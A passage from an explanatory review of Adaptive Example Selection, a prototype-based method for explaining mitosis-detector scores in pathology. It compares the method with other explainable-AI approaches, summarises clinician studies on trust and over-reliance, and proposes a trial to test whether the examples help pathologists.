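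Five of the 74 concepts corresponded to artefacts. On the prostate slides, three of the ten concepts that contributed most to the classification had no diagnostic value and reflected blur or the edge of the tissue. Sun and colleagues set the unwanted concepts to zero and trained the classifier again:

| Slides | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer in lymph nodes | 0.907 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
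| Prostate cancer | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

AUC measures how well the scores rank cancerous slides above normal ones, where 1 is perfect. Performance barely changed, and even the rise in accuracy on the lymph nodes amounts to only two or three slides out of 129. This shows that the network can classify slides about as well without the artefacts, but not that it is now more accurate on unfamiliar slides. A reviewer for MICCAI, a medical imaging conference, suggested testing this by adding artefacts or using slides with a domain shift, but accepted that this was beyond the paper's scope.

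If a similar system scored the doubtful cell highly because of blur, a pathologist could remove the blur concept, and the next version of the classifier would not use it. The controls in AES don't change the detector, so replacing a blurred prototype gives the pathologist a clearer image but doesn't affect how the detector responds to blur.

### Explaining in pathologists' own words

An explanation can use pathologists' own terms instead of pictures. Mittmann and colleagues took this approach for the Gleason system, which grades prostate cancer mainly by the shape and arrangement of its glands. Their network, GleasonXAI, outlines areas of tissue and labels each with a description such as "poorly formed glands". Each description belongs to one of the Gleason patterns, so the grading follows from the descriptions.

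This took a great deal of labelling. The project involved 54 pathologists from ten countries, and three pathologists marked the features in each of the 1,015 images. Mittmann and colleagues trained the network to reproduce the spread of opinion at each pixel instead of settling disagreements by majority vote. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. GleasonXAI scored 0.713 for the Gleason patterns, against 0.691 for a network trained on the patterns directly, so using the descriptions did not reduce accuracy.

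The model did worst on rare features. It never ranked the rarest descriptions as most likely, including comedonecrosis, which is dead tissue within the tumour that matters for assessing risk. The pathologists often disagreed about these features too. For the four most disputed descriptions, between 88 and 95 per cent of the marked pixels were marked by only one pathologist. Overall, a majority agreed on the Gleason pattern for 97.5 per cent of the tissue pixels but on the description for only 86.4 per cent, so pathologists can evidently reach the same grade for different reasons.

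For the doubtful cell, an explanation of this kind might read "ragged outline, no nuclear membrane" or "smooth, round fragments". A pathologist could read it faster than a row of pictures and check each feature against the cell. But someone would first have to label those features in thousands of cells, and the pathologist still could not see why the network classified the outline as ragged. AES needs only the usual labels, and leaves the pathologist to describe the resemblance.

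Training the detector on the share of pathologists who called each cell mitotic would also help AES indirectly, by giving it a more meaningful score to explain. A score near 0.67 would then correspond to two of three pathologists calling the cell mitotic.

### Is explaining graded confidence new?

Banik and colleagues contrast AES with "prior methods focused on discrete class predictions", a contrast that is partly accurate. Mohammed and colleagues also note that most explanation methods were designed for classification, and that methods for images with numerical outputs have received much less attention. A typical heat map is meant to explain why a model labeled a cell mitotic, not why it gave the cell a score of 0.55 instead of 0.95.

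The claim is too broad, though, to describe all earlier work. LIME can fit its formula to a network's probabilities, and LRP distributes a numerical output among the pixels. In ProtoPNet, evidence from both classes adds up to a graded score, as in the calculation for the doubtful cell. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound* describes a network that gives a probability of malignancy. A high probability means that the malignant prototypes in its display contributed much more than the benign ones. This is nearly the explanation that AES offers, except that the prototypes are part of the network.

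Some prototype methods were designed for numerical outputs. Mohammed and colleagues describe two by Hesse and co-workers: INSightR-Net (2022), which grades the severity of diabetic eye disease, and ExPeRT (2024), which estimates the age of a brain from a scan. ExPeRT takes a weighted average of the known values for the prototypes within a certain distance. If no prototype is close enough, it makes no prediction. This is arguably less misleading than the baseline of 0.50 that the AES formula could return for a cell unlike any in the pool.

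*Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) and *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) deal with confidence itself. Their method searches for a change to the input that would move the model's confidence above or below a level chosen by the user. In their example, a model predicts whether an employee will resign, and its confidence would have been 40 per cent if the employee's daily rate had been 400 instead of 300. The 2022 paper defines confidence as the gap between the two highest probabilities, so a mitosis score of 0.55 has a confidence of only 0.10, because the other class has 0.45.

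Changing one property of a cell in a photograph is much harder than changing one number in an employee's record. AES instead shows the pathologist a contradicting prototype, which is a real cell with a different score. But the two cells will differ in many ways at once, so the comparison can't isolate what changed the score.

Radial basis functions have also been used to measure confidence before. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) describes a method that stores an average feature vector, or centroid, for each class and uses an input's highest Gaussian similarity to any centroid as the confidence. With centroids at positions 0 and 2 and a width of 1, a cell halfway between them at position 1 would have a confidence of 0.61, and a cell far from both at position 6 would have only 0.0003. The method therefore distinguishes a borderline cell from an unfamiliar one, while the approximated AES scores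 for the same positions are nearly the same, at 0.55 and 0.50. But a centroid is an average, so there is no picture of it to show a pathologist.

The combination of features in AES seems to be new. It uses a few whole, real cells from both classes, fits them to the score around one case, and leaves the detector unchanged. None of these other methods does all three, and the combination is sensible for a laboratory that already has a detector it trusts. This is a narrower contribution than being the first to explain graded confidence.

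Neither Banik and colleagues' abstract nor the one for *Adaptive Example Selection* names a competing method or reports an experiment against one, so the abstracts don't show whether the combination works better. Plain retrieval would be the most informative comparison, because it can use the same pool and feature vectors. If a similarity-weighted average of the nearest cells' scores came as close to the detector's score as AES does, the extra complexity of the fit would be hard to justify.

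## Whether the explanations are accurate and help pathologists

AES would have better fidelity than plain retrieval if it came closer to the detector's scores, but its examples could still misrepresent the detector or fail to help anyone. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what made the network produce the score. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) define faithfulness as how well an explanation matches the model's causal behaviour. An explanation is useful if people make better decisions with it than without it.

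### A close match for the wrong reason

Suppose a detector has learned to respond to a bluish stain and gives a bluish apoptotic body a score of 0.85. The nearest labelled cells are bluish mitotic figures with high scores, so AES estimates 0.84, closely matching the detector's score. As with the squares that Hägele and colleagues painted on cancer images, the examples would look convincing but wouldn't show that the detector had responded to the stain.

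Developers could test for this by altering the image. If they recoloured the cell to match another scanner and its score fell to 0.40, colour must have affected the score, because the cell's shape had not changed. AES would find new neighbours for the recoloured cell and might match the 0.40 just as closely, so R² would not reveal the problem. Blurring the edge of the chromosomes or replacing the tissue around the cell would test other possible causes.

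AES could also choose images because of a resemblance that the detector ignores. For example, a hypothetical detector might use two features, the raggedness of the outline, which determines the score, and the stain, which has no effect on it. The new cell has a raggedness of 1.0 and a stain value of 3.0, or (1.0, 3.0). One labelled cell, at (1.1, 0.0), has almost the same outline but a different stain. Another, at (0.2, 3.0), has a much smoother outline but the same stain. Their distances from the new cell are 3.0 and 0.8, so a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives them similarities of 0.01 and 0.73. The smoother cell counts as far more similar, although it shares only its stain with the new cell. Multiplying each feature by its weight in the detector's formula before measuring distance would correct this, but neither AES abstract mentions such a step.

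Varying the colours of the training images can also reduce the problem. *Towards interactive AI-authoring with prototypical few-shot classifiers in histopathology* describes a prototype-based tissue classifier trained in this way on images from a single scanner. It was about 90 per cent accurate on both the original dataset and images from several other scanners. Innani and colleagues recommend collecting prototypes from several institutions, which would make the pool more likely to contain a cell with both the right shape and stain.

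Researchers could also test whether AES's explanations depend on the detector at all. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work in which many heat-map methods failed this kind of test. Researchers could replace the trained detector with one whose weights are random, and have pathologists compare the two sets of examples without knowing which is which. Pathologists might find both sets equally convincing, because a labelled mitotic figure looks like one whichever network selected it. In that case, their confidence would come from the pictures, and they would learn little about the detector.

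Even a completely faithful explanation can do harm. If the detector mistakes an apoptotic body for a dividing cell because its DNA is dark, the mitotic prototypes correctly show what the detector responded to, but they may persuade a pathologist to accept a cell they would otherwise have rejected.

An explanation can also help pathologists without being accurate. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that an explanation added to a finished model can give clinicians evidence for their own decisions even if it doesn't represent the model truthfully. With AES, a labelled apoptotic body shown beside a doubtful cell could remind the pathologist what to look for, even if the detector responded to something else. This argument supports using AES as a set of reference pictures, but not the claim that clinicians can use the pictures to "visualize model reasoning".

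### What the AES paper tested

Banik and colleagues report a figure for fidelity. Their claim that the explanations "faithfully capture local decision boundaries" is also about fidelity, because it concerns where the approximated score crosses the threshold, not what in the image put the cell on one side of it. Their abstract mentions no experiment that altered images to find out what the detector responds to.

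Neither that abstract nor the one for *Adaptive Example Selection* mentions a pathologist looking at an explanation, or any comparison of decisions made with and without the examples. Pathologists presumably labelled the images in the pool, but that doesn't test whether the display helps them. The statement that AES "enables clinicians" to assess uncertainty therefore describes an intended use.

Other prototype projects have at least asked experts for their opinions. Mohammed and colleagues surveyed three people who count cells. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, two radiologists rated five benign and five malignant prototypes from a network for three-dimensional mammograms, and generally found the benign ones more clinically meaningful. Innani and colleagues recommend measuring how far pathologists agree that prototypes are relevant,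 and using counter-prototypes to study the boundary between classes. AES already retrieves contradicting images, so Pattern Computer could do both with little extra work. Such ratings would help identify irrelevant prototypes like those Choukali and colleagues got from ProtoPNet, but a relevant image can still lead to a wrong decision.

### How doctors perform with examples

The closest precedent for a test of AES is a study by Nicolson and colleagues, in which nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The study had three stages, at least a day apart, with 65 images in each. Participants saw only the image in the first stage, the image and a model's estimate in the second, and both with an explanation in the third. The model was a ProtoPNet adapted to estimate age in intervals of about two weeks, and its explanations paired parts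 of the new image with parts of training images.

| What the clinicians saw | Average error | Estimates within the model's range | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 days | 35% | 3.18 |
| Image and model's estimate | 15.7 days | 70% | 3.33 |
| Image, estimate and prototypes | 14.3 days | 73% | 3.39 |

The estimate alone accounted for 7.8 of the 9.2 days of improvement. The further gain with prototypes was not statistically significant, although the clinicians' confidence rose significantly. Six clinicians improved with the prototypes, one of them by only 0.2 days, and four got worse. Individual changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. These changes are compatible with an average benefit of about 4.5 days or an average harm of about 1.7 days, so the study is too small to show whether the prototypes helped. Everyone also went through the stages in the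 same order, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

The clinicians' age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Those who afterwards said the explanations were helpful tended to be the ones who had improved. One clinician whose error grew by 4.4 days wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Another could not understand why some explanations referred to fetuses of completely different ages.

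Pathologists might do better with AES. They identify mitotic figures by eye every day, whereas sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring it, and none of those in the study had been trained to judge it by eye. AES also shows whole cells, which should be easier to compare than patches of a skull. But the sonographers had a lot to gain from help because they lacked this training, and experienced pathologists may have less to gain.

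*Proto-Caps* describes a study with a clearer result. Six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, with three kinds of support: a network's prediction alone, the prediction with scores for the nodule's visible attributes, or the prediction with both the scores and prototype images of the attributes. The explanations increased the radiologists' accuracy when the prediction was correct, but tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when the prediction was wrong. The radiologists still reported that the explanations matched their own diagnostic criteria and were useful guidance. With only six radiologists, the size of either effect is uncertain, but the results would fit with explanations that made the network more persuasive without making its mistakes easier to spot.

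Examples may also help pathologists less than pointing to the relevant part of the image. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Prinster and colleagues (2024) found that radiologists given local explanations, based on features of the image, were more accurate than those given global, prototype-based ones. They also became more receptive to the AI's advice, mostly without realizing it. This result may not apply to AES, whose examples are not global because it chooses them for each case. The result is still a reason to test AES against a display that outlines the chromosomes.

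### When the advice is wrong

Doctors can follow bad advice even when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured responses to supposed AI advice, not the effect of a real product in a clinic.

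Explanations may not expose an AI's mistakes as people usually hope. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared several visual and written explanations of AI diagnoses. Each physician saw one correct and one incorrect diagnosis with each type of explanation. About half trusted the incorrect diagnosis across all the types. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. With the best format, a box around the abnormality and a written report, 32 per cent of diagnoses were still false and another 20 per cent were partly false. The study did not include example-based explanations, so it is unclear whether real images would do better.

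There is good evidence that explanations can help people reject bad advice. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which experts who saw heat maps were more likely to follow accurate predictions and to overrule wrong ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes a different experiment that varied whether the recommendations were correct. Clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. The review also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that people find highly reassuring. This is a concern for AES because a row of clear mitotic figures beside a doubtful cell is very reassuring.

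How the software presents its advice may matter as much as the type of explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2021 study in which users often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to review the case deliberately. An AES display could prompt such a review by asking pathologists to classify the cell before they see the score and the prototypes. It could also show the contradicting images first.

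### What a detector did for mitotic scoring

*Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology* (2025) tested AI assistance on the task AES is ultimately meant to support, but used a different product that showed no explanatory examples. The software came from Primaa, a Paris company whose staff were among the authors. It drew boxes around suspected mitotic figures and circles around the hotspots. The paper's conclusion refers to "explainable AI tools", but the display didn't explain why the software had marked a particular cell.

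Two junior pathologists scored 50 breast tumours that the hospital had handled between February 2020 and June 2021. Half were from biopsies and half from surgery. In the first session, each pathologist had the software for half the slides. Several weeks later, they scored all the slides again with the halves swapped. They could count wherever they liked, including outside the software's hotspot. The correct answer for each tumour was the score agreed by three experts, who had initially disagreed on 17 of the 50.

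| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's accuracy | 62% | 76% |
| Second reader's accuracy | 64% | 78% |
| First reader's agreement with the experts (kappa) | 0.378 | 0.629 |
| Second reader's agreement with the experts (kappa) | 0.457 | 0.726 |
| Agreement between the two readers (kappa) | 0.482 | 0.672 |
| Slides on which the readers' counting areas overlapped | 44% | 60% |

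The abstract presents the readers' agreement with the experts as agreement between observers. The two readers' agreement with each other rose less, from 0.482 to 0.672.

All of the improvement came from tumours with more mitotic figures. On the 29 tumours that the experts gave the lowest score of 1, the readers were right in 55 of 58 readings both with and without AI. With AI, correct readings rose from 1 to 6 out of 18 on tumours with a score of 2, and from 7 to 16 out of 24 on those with a score of 3. The readers changed 18 scores and gained 14 correct ones, so at most two changes can have replaced a right score with a wrong one. They did much better with imperfect advice than the mammogram experiment would suggest, though the result comes from two people at one hospital.

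The detector was not very accurate. In an earlier test on slides from the same hospital, it found 43.8 per cent of the mitotic figures, and only 27.6 per cent of the cells it marked were mitotic figures (an F1 score of about 0.34). It could still be useful for finding hotspots, which requires less accuracy than classifying individual cells. If a detector misses half the mitotic figures in every area and spreads its false alarms evenly, the area with the most marked cells is still the area with the most dividing cells. The paper attributes the gains mainly to more consistent hotspots, which AES would not affect.

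An earlier study by Pantanowitz and colleagues, which the Primaa paper uses as a comparison, tested a task closer to the one AES might improve. The pathologists counted dividing cells in small areas selected in advance, so they did not have to find a hotspot, and AI assistance raised the accuracy of their scores by 11.82 per cent. Marking cells therefore seems to help in itself. Neither study shows whether explaining the marks would help further.

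### Trust, adoption and other fields

In its 2025 press release, Pattern Computer promises that AES will make AI transparent, increase clinicians' trust and drive "broader adoption of AI across clinical practices". The claim of transparency has some basis, because the examples show a pathologist which labelled cells approximately account for a score, which the score alone does not. But they don't show which features of those cells the detector responded to, so the claim that AES "transforms black-box models into clear, understandable tools" is exaggerated.

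Pattern Computer reports no measurements of trust. More trust is also a poor goal in itself, because a pathologist who trusts a detector more will follow more of its mistakes. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites two relevant reviews. Asan and colleagues argue that trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible, and Rosenbacke and colleagues found that explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect. Pattern Computer's press release promises less "blind trust", but it contains no evidence that AES helps pathologists judge when to trust the detector.

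In the ultrasound study, prototypes did not significantly change trust, and most of the change that did occur was in the wrong direction. The clinicians also became less comfortable with using machine learning for this task in their own practice, and their average rating fell from 4.30 out of 5 before the study to 3.50 after it. The explanations may not have caused this drop, since the clinicians had also seen the model make mistakes, but the result gives little reason to assume that prototypes lead to adoption.

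The claim that AES can work in other fields is mathematically plausible, although the abstracts cover only mitosis detection. The method needs a score, a feature vector and a pool of labelled cases, and many classifiers can supply all three. But the examples might not mean much to users in other fields. A pathologist can compare two cells at a glance, while a bank employee shown two similar loan records would have to compare dozens of numbers. AES would also have few examples to choose from for rare diseases, which the release names as a possible use.

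### A trial of the examples

To find out whether AES helps pathologists, researchers could have them classify the same cells with no AI, with the detector's score, and with both the score and the AES prototypes. The score-only condition is essential for separating the effect of the prototypes from that of the score. In the ultrasound study, this kind of condition showed that most of the 9.2-day improvement came from the model's estimate.

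Each pathologist would see every cell under all three conditions, in random order and several weeks apart. A set of 120 cells might include 80 that the detector classified correctly, 20 false alarms and 20 mitotic figures that it scored below the threshold. The mistakes should be ones the detector actually made, because AES needs a real score and feature vector to build its explanation. Some should be high-confidence mistakes, which are likely to have the most convincing examples, and some should come from a scanner absent from the detector's training data. A panel using the PHH3 stain could supply the correct answers. The researchers would need to report separately on cells that nobody can classify reliably from H&E.

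The trial should also report pathologists' accuracy separately for cells the detector classified correctly and cells it misclassified, because an average can hide a harmful effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that adding prototypes raises pathologists' accuracy from 90 to 94 per cent when the detector is right and lowers it from 50 to 30 per cent when the detector is wrong. If the detector is right about 90 per cent of the cells, overall accuracy rises from 86 to 87.6 per cent. If it is right about only 80 per cent, overall accuracy falls from 82 to 81.2 per cent. The same explanations could therefore help pathologists in one laboratory and harm their accuracy in another where the detector makes more mistakes.

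Nicolson and colleagues' definitions of reliance would work here with a small change. Under their definition, clinicians over-rely on a model when they move towards its prediction even though their own unaided estimate was more accurate. For a yes-or-no classification, over-reliance would mean that a pathologist who was right without AI switched to the detector's wrong answer. Under-reliance would mean keeping a wrong answer when the detector had the right one. Pathologists sometimes change their minds without any advice, so they should read some cells twice without AI to measure how often this happens.

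Ten readers would probably be too few, given how differently the sonographers responded. A larger trial is feasible. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with different formats of written explanation. Forty pathologists each reading 120 cells would provide 4,800 classifications under each condition. They could also count the dividing cells in a few complete hotspots from tumours near a grading cut-off, to test whether the examples change any grades.

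With enough readers, a fourth condition would be worth adding, in which pathologists saw the score with the same number of labelled images chosen by plain retrieval or taken from a textbook. If they did just as well with those, the benefit would come from having pictures for comparison, and a laboratory could get it without AES.
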